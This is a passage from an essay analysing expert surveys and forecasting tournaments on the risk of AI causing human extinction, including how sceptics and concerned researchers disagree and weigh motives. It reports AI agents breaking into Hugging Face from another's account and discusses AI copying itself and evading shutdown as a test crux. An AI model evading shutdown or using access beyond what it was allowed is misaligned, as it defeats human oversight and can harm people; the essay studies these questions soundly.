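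Only the first and fourth rows are similar enough to compare directly. The 59 safety leaders had been invited to a summit on existential risk and had agreed to have their answers published. Their median was two and a half times that of the conference authors, even though their question had a deadline. The safety leaders have probably studied the arguments far more closely than the conference authors. But people rarely choose a career preventing a disaster they consider impossible, so the group would have been more worried than average even if its members had learned nothing new.

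The conference authors are selected too, though less obviously. A researcher who became convinced that AI would probably kill everyone might stop publishing work that makes it more capable, and would then drop out of the sample. Employees of the leading companies, who are among the first to see new systems, are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts looks for names.

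Pooling the groups doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on how much weight is given to people who specialise in the danger. The mean for the 59 leaders and the 1,489 conference authors who answered the extinction questions is 18.8% if every person counts equally, hardly different from the conference authors' own mean, and 26% if each group counts equally.

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving repeated his estimate of about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Smartmania notes that Palisade acknowledges the sample is not representative. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, people with something to say were more willing to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.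 The interviews are good evidence of what these twelve people believe and why, but not of how many of their colleagues agree.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study shows how the threshold for a catastrophe can matter more than the choice of experts. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity? Inside The Growing Apocalypse Fears* gives the study's 10% estimate for a catastrophe directly after Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans. But under the study's definition, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The estimate also assumes that nobody introduces further safeguards. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so any agreement among its 272 participants is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same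 figure separately.

About 55% of the 103 respondents to Cybernews's survey wanted to slow or pause the development of the most powerful models. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way, so the survey can't establish that most researchers hold this view.

Two reports on this survey also give opposite impressions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, emphasises the danger from the systems themselves. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article in the French magazine Alliancy, states in its headline that researchers mainly fear how people will use AI. The survey partly supports both. About 30% of respondents found it very credible that AI would pose a major threat to humanity within five years if it learns to improve itself. But when they had to name the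 main danger of the next ten years, 38% chose malicious use, 28% chose economic and political effects, and fewer chose alignment than either.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The surveys so far mostly collect a single opinion about a distant event, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The institute asks participants for their reasons as well as numbers.

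So far the panel's experts expect faster change than the public does but much slower change than the heads of the leading AI companies do. They forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The public expects less progress than the experts do on 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expects AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century".

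The experts differ widely. On the mathematics question in the table, a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. That question is about a single, well-defined achievement, and it falls under the first of the five questions, the one specialists know most about. It would be surprising if they agreed more closely about whether AI will kill people.

In late spring 2026 the institute did ask about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. That is more than 800 million people, a far higher threshold than the MIT study's but still well short of extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writer knows of to forecast such things. The article's answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though it describes the odds as still worryingly high.

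### Two misreadings

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of a leading AI society when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon for 92.5% of the respondents. He published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

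Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that the survey had not asked about danger. Someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and still consider it a grave threat. Russell, for example, had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey. The two also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

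Dafoe and Russell were right, and later results make this clearer. AI Impacts' latest survey gave a date of 2042, which is 26 years after 2016, so an expert who had given Etzioni that date would have counted towards his 92.5%. Yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median risk of 10%. Etzioni asked when people will build superintelligence, which is part of the first question, and used the responses to answer all five. His survey did give some support to the narrower claim that few of these experts expected the danger to arrive soon.

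The Forecasting Research Institute misreported forecasts from its own panel in a 2025 report. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what happened. The average answer for rapid progress was about 23%. The report presented forecasts of this kind as the probability that the events would happen, an error the institute later corrected.

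The two quantities can be very different. Suppose every panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average answer is 23%, although nobody expects most of the panel to see rapid progress. Now suppose every panelist sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. The average is again 23%, but now it is also the probability they give to the panel agreeing on rapid progress. Readers can't tell from the published average which case they are looking at. Even in the second case, the forecast is about what the panelists will say in 2030, and it matches the probability of rapid progress only if they judge correctly what has happened.

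## Why experts who argue with each other still disagree

Most people in these surveys answered alone, so some of their disagreement might disappear if they heard one another's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. The first test was its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts turned out to be about equally accurate on the near-term questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

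The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team saw another team's forecasts and reasons. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts, so participants had a reason to share strong arguments.

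Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was widest for AI. Most of the difference over AI was about whether it would cause mass death at all. Dividing the second row of the table by the first suggests that, if such a catastrophe happened, superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at about 18% and experts at about 25%. These figures are rough because the two medians for each group may come from different people, but they are much closer together than the estimates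 in the table.

Some readers and participants thought the debate had been too shallow to test anything. Damien Laird, a participant, recalled that comments and messages declined as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he was unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI, because he had spent so much time on a forum where few doubted it. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments for extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. McCluskey's complaint about expertise is only partly fair, because the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but the other complaints are harder to dismiss.

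### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute designed its second test partly to answer these critics. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It published the results in 2024.

Eleven of the 22 participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the other eleven, the concerned group, to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. Choosing people this way guarantees a wide gap, so the useful result is how much the gap changed, since its size can't show how far apart experts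 usually are.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It did not include outcomes in which billions of people live on under the control of machines. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the focus on extinction might be misleading. He thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

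The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group did not study the sceptics' arguments in a comparable way, so the project was a better test of whether arguments for alarm persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

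| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but argument explains little of the change. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

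The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought this more likely than existential catastrophe, partly because they believed that some people would be very hard to kill. Even for an outcome that didn't require killing nearly everyone, the two medians differed by a factor of 32.

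### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked AI sceptics and people worried about AI for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched well. For the worried side, sceptics listed the difficulty of alignment, the pressure on companies to be incautious, and instrumental convergence. For the sceptical side, the worried group wrote that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The question tested a common explanation among worried people for the disagreement, which is that sceptics have not understood the case for worrying.

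The sceptics had spent two working weeks on the subject and could state the opposing case, yet their median estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain much of their scepticism. However, people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

It might explain more of the scepticism among ordinary AI researchers, who have not spent 80 hours on the question. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with research experience or graduate training in AI, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

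The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. These were tendencies, and many people held mixed views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

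Those who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Of the people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the idea that well, so the 15% represents about four of them. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring this gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. (The abstract gives the impression that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In fact 21% knew it well or fairly well, and others had at least come across it.)

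Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because people who think the danger is imaginary have less reason to read about AI safety than people who are already worried. A person's colleagues could also influence both. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have encountered both the terminology and the concern. There were fewer than a dozen of them, but in a sample this small they could produce much of the correlation. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

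The survey also measured only one kind of familiarity. It did not measure knowledge of the research on how slowly institutions adopt technology, which sceptics consider important. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning, but this does not show that learning more statistics would make them less concerned.

Field's study included an experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings: a calm account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dwells on other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants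 rated the nine statements before and after reading. Russell's readers found their text more convincing than the other groups found theirs, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on beliefs.

This is weak evidence that arguments have no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. They also spent only a few minutes with an excerpt, which is much less exposure to the arguments than the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had. Still, the two results are consistent, and neither gives much reason to hope that explaining the danger better would persuade most sceptics.

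### The search for cruxes

People who understand each other may still disagree because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name a crux, an event that would substantially change their estimates if it happened or didn't happen. The participants and organisers of the adversarial collaboration produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which are due to be resolved by 2030.

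A good crux needs to have a real chance of going either way and to make a difference when it does. Rosenberg and colleagues measure both at once with a quantity called the value of information. Write U for existential catastrophe by 2100 and C for the candidate event. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

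measures how far an estimate has moved from p to q. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary percentage scale. The highest possible value comes from a question that reveals for certain whether U will happen, so it is convenient to give each crux as a percentage of that maximum.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to about 15.7%. The value of information is then 2.1% of the maximum, which is about as high as the concerned group's best questions scored, even though it sounds low.

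The table shows how the median participant in each group judged some of the candidates. For comparison, the medians at the start were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
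| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

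The first event was the best crux for bringing the groups together. For it to happen, METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, or a similar body would have to reach this conclusion about AI operating "in the wild". A sceptic under the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change it either way. Another participant, under the alias Yael, put it at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they did not. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 percentage points in the first case and shrink to about 19 in the second.

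Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the method combines into about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, down one point from the original 22.7. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, this removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Blake and Yael are the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, so the best crux anybody found would typically close about a twentieth of the gap. Most of that would come from the concerned person becoming less worried after years without bad news.

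In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the agents launched their attack from somebody else's computing account, which is relevant to part of this crux. But Hugging Face shut them out, so the incident does not settle whether AI could evade deactivation. Even a clear yes would leave the groups far apart, because the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%.

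Several subjects common in public debate were nearly useless as cruxes. For the median person in both groups, there was no value in learning how fast the American economy would grow, whether the government would require testing of AI before release, or whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on each question, and some were poorly worded, so better questions on the same subjects might be more useful. Still, when two people cite growth figures in an argument about extinction, a listener has reason to doubt that the figures would change either person's mind.

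Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group would take notice if alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if alignment researchers changed theirs. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and had not convinced him so far, so a change in their views might not affect his. People may follow their peers out of loyalty, or because a change of mind among people they trust suggests there is new information. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

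There is also a mathematical limit on how much any near-term question could have been expected to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if one question would greatly reduce a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with. The low scores suggest that few people in either group expected the rest of the decade to settle the matter, but given this limit, they don't show that the participants were stubborn.

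### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing specialists. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for a near-term event that would substantially change the estimate, then for a later event that would matter if the first had happened, and so on. The answers form a tree whose branches represent different futures, each ending in a probability of extinction.

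The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters made a one-minute forecast on each, and the researchers used these forecasts and ratings from stand-ins for the concerned experts to choose a smaller set for closer study. One of these was whether, by 2030, AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of ordinary rights or services. It would count, for example, if AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for over a year.

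Among questions due by 2030, this one had the highest value of information for both groups, averaging 3.55% of the maximum for the superforecasters and 1.26% for the experts. The superforecasters' average depends heavily on one person, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That is about 25% of the maximum by the formula above. The average for the other seven would be about 0.5%. An average over eight people should therefore not carry much weight, but a very unlikely event can be a good crux if it would change someone's forecast enough.

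By the superforecasters' ratings, the method's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. They were more often about alignment and actual harm, while nearly half of the websites' questions were about the pace of AI progress.

Combining questions also changed estimates more than any single crux did. Seven superforecasters considered four events together: the loss of rights, AI being shut down for seeking power, an AI disaster that kills over a million people without an effective response, and expert agreement that extinction-level pathogens will soon be practical to make. If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about a third of its present level. Enough bad news would therefore make these sceptics much more worried, although two of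 the four events have until 2050 to happen.

Two of the seven had already raised their estimates between July 2023 and early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether events in those months or working through the scenarios caused the increases. The values of information in both projects also depend on what people say they would think later, which nobody can check until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

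### Agreement over a longer period

Extending the period removes much of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
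| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the last row is not the sum of the others. Many sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but later. One called a 1% risk "a high risk".

The estimates of 40% and 30% make the two groups look closer than they are. Bad outcomes here include a world where people survive but are miserable, and the sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that human misuse of AI would cause this by 2100. The groups differ greatly on extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause it at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%, a factor of 600. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the estimates were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17.

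The groups nearly agreed on something close to the first of the five questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outdo humans at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed about whether such systems will acquire goals that lead them to kill people, whether killing everyone would still be hard for them, and how well society would respond.

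They also disagreed about how long it would take AI to turn mental ability into power. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks will still need people, that robots will lag behind software, and that people may decide not to deploy the most capable systems. These are reasons to expect a delay, but they hardly explain one of 350 years after AI has surpassed people at nearly all mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a question for further research.

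People who foresee the same event may still disagree about what it would mean. The participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, far faster than any growth on record. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Both camps included people who would be more worried and people who would be less worried. Some thought such growth would prove that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that if humanity had survived a year like that, it must have found a way to control very capable machines.

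### Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

Many of these differences rested on assumptions that had little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to end suddenly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, led to the extinction of many others, such as large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, but neither side can show that its own is the right comparison for superintelligence.

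The choice of comparison also determines who has to prove what. Sceptics said that extinction requires a long series of failures, so anyone who predicts it must show that each one is plausible. Yael, from the concerned group, countered that survival also requires many things to go right. As in the calculations about chains of steps, either outcome looks unlikely when it is described as a series of things that must all happen. The sceptics also gave little weight to arguments with several theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group relied more on theory, partly because they feared that the first clear demonstration might come too late.

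Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a similar account in their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology. They described their own position and the expectation of imminent superintelligence as two worldviews, each made up of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. These parts support one another, which makes it hard to understand one worldview from inside the other. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did unless there is specific evidence that it won't. Someone who thinks of AI as a new species will instead want evidence that the old pattern still applies.

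Vocabulary can hide such assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor cannot simply give a late date when asked when superintelligence will arrive, because they reject assumptions that give the word its usual meaning. The two sides also describe the present differently. Many people cite the rapid adoption of chatbots as evidence that AI is changing the world fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that adoption has been especially rapid, given how much people use the tools. This account fits the two clusters in Field's survey, and it explains why refuting one claim rarely changes a person's overall view. But it can also become an excuse for leaving factual disputes unsettled, even though worldviews include factual claims and some of those will turn out to be false.

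Temperament may matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and 22 people are too few to establish a pattern. Neither trait would be evidence of whose estimate was closer to the truth.

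### Disagreement and the strength of the evidence

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, their estimates must be equal. Real people who continue to disagree must therefore have started from different assumptions, doubt each other's reasoning, or be reasoning badly themselves. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did at least the first two.

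Different starting points matter less as evidence accumulates. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by some factor, which depends on how much better the event's happening would explain the evidence than its not happening. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% agree completely about this factor. Their estimates then change as follows:

| Factor | Sceptic, starting at 0.1% | Concerned person, starting at 25% |
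|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.001% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.97% |

Evidence with a factor of ten is strong by most standards, but it leaves the sceptic at 1% and the concerned person at 77%. Only very strong evidence, in either direction, brings their estimates close together. In practice they also disagree about the factor. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, while some members of the concerned group would be reassured that the evaluators had caught it in time.

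The failure to converge therefore suggests that in 2023 the evidence about extinction was too weak to overcome people's starting assumptions, though this may not be the only explanation. Stubbornness could produce the same result even with strong evidence, but it is less likely here because the organisers had looked for cooperative people and paid them by the hour, not for defending a side, and most participants could state their opponents' case.

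Although the evidence is weak, one group may have chosen the better comparison and be nearly right, so the truth need not lie halfway between the two estimates. But careful people looked at the same evidence for weeks, and most stayed close to their original estimates. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims that the evidence alone makes extinction nearly certain or nearly impossible. Much of the confidence in such a claim must come from what the speaker assumed beforehand.

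The evidence has changed since the adversarial collaboration ended in May 2023, more than three years before the Hugging Face attack. Its sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory had. Most of its questions are due to be answered by 2030. The institute can then check whether the sceptics became more worried after bad news, and whether the concerned group became calmer if none came.

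## How much weight to give opinions that conflict

A listener who can't test a speaker's starting assumptions has to decide how far to trust the speaker. In the dispute over AI, each side says the other should not be trusted because it has something to gain. These accusations appeal to outsiders, who can discover interests more easily than errors of reasoning, but nearly everyone who speaks about AI has some interest.

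### What each group has to gain

In September 2026 Hinton said that people who see no chance of AI doing any damage, "like Jensen Huang, have a large financial interest" in not slowing it down, because Huang wants to sell more chips. NDTV Profit also quotes him saying that American politicians seldom contradict Huang because he "has Trump's ear". Huang's financial interest is obvious, since Nvidia's sales depend on how fast other companies build data centres. But Hinton overstated Huang's position. Huang said there was zero chance of the world ending by 2030, and he has called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

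Other critics accuse the laboratories of spreading fear deliberately, but they disagree about why. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", because a product that could threaten civilisation must be powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document in which the company described the new model's training and failures. The card gave an alarming account of the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and human interventions behind it. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, so a frightening one can serve as free advertising.

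Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives also want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies write themselves and that burden smaller and foreign competitors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, says doom arguments help laboratories "recruit certain types of folks".

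Some evidence counts against the advertising theory. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reports that bankers wanted the companies to sound less alarming before selling shares to the public. If that is right, the incentive has partly reversed, and an alarming statement from a company in late 2026 is harder to explain as advertising than one from 2023. The theory about regulation is harder to test, because a company that was sincerely afraid would also ask for regulation.

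A company's conduct can reveal more than its statements. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* says that Anthropic refused to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. This is awkward for a company that says it fears its own technology, but a company can fear both AI and falling behind, so its conduct doesn't show that the fear is false. Axios points out that almost any statement by a laboratory sounds suspicious, because a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed AI up looks either hypocritical or manipulative. If listeners would be suspicious whatever a company said, their suspicion can't help them tell its true statements from its false ones.

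Safety researchers would lose funding, status and perhaps their jobs if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Some of them say so. In an interview with Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. According to Smartmania, her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. His belief may be correct, but it also lets him keep a job he might otherwise feel obliged to give up.

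Critics of the alarm have interests of their own. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Guerrero-Saade works for SentinelOne, which sells protection against cyberattacks, and sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, one of the laboratories whose arguments he dismisses.

Social pressure can matter as much as money. According to Qureshi's summary, Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies Silicon Valley's culture, thinks "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there. An engineer who wants colleagues' respect therefore has a reason to sound relaxed about AI's dangers. Among people who work on AI safety, the pressure is probably to sound worried.

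### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to TechSpot, he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 until July 2026, then moved to Anthropic, which means he resigned after about two months there. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible words for the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

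His message spread further than earlier warnings had, but the attention it received is not evidence that he was right. Fortune (2026) notes that he appeared on several news programmes the day he posted it and that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously.

The resignation itself is better evidence, at least of his sincerity, because he gave up a job at a company that was preparing to sell its shares to the public. He may have wanted attention, but a company would hardly advertise its product by having an employee call the company irresponsible. Statements by people who stayed are weaker evidence because they required less sacrifice. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) asked whether he and his colleagues would do that once the share sale made them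 rich.

In Prospect, Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had started such a large debate. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, partly answers this objection in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may be more worried because they know more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and if the early recruits who are now senior were also unusually worried when they joined, their greater concern may not come from what they have learned since.

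Other insiders disagreed with Coxon. The Albanian-language news site Mesazhi relays a BBC report on people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some of whom answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail and evidence. Coxon has admitted that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Fraser's objection is fair against someone who claims certainty, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% doesn't assume that outcome is inevitable.

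Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said that colleagues joked partly because the warnings were so old. He founded an AI safety research company this year, so he has a commercial reason to want people to take some dangers seriously, and he named several that need preventing. The jokes show that insiders do not all agree, but they are weak evidence of who is right, since people also joke about claims they have merely heard too often.

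### Motive and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should reduce the weight of someone's word. Write D for the claim that AI will cause extinction this century and W for a speaker's warning. Then

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before × P(W | D) / P(W | not D).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the warning is if D is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener starts by giving D a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning that is ten times more likely if D is true raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If the speaker would probably have warned either way, and the ratio is only 1.5, the estimate rises to about 7%.

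The table gives invented figures for three speakers, each of whom either warns or reassures.

| Speaker | Warns if D is true | Warns if D is false | 5% becomes, after a warning | 5% becomes, after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 60% | 6% | 34% | 2.2% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Gains from reassurance | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |

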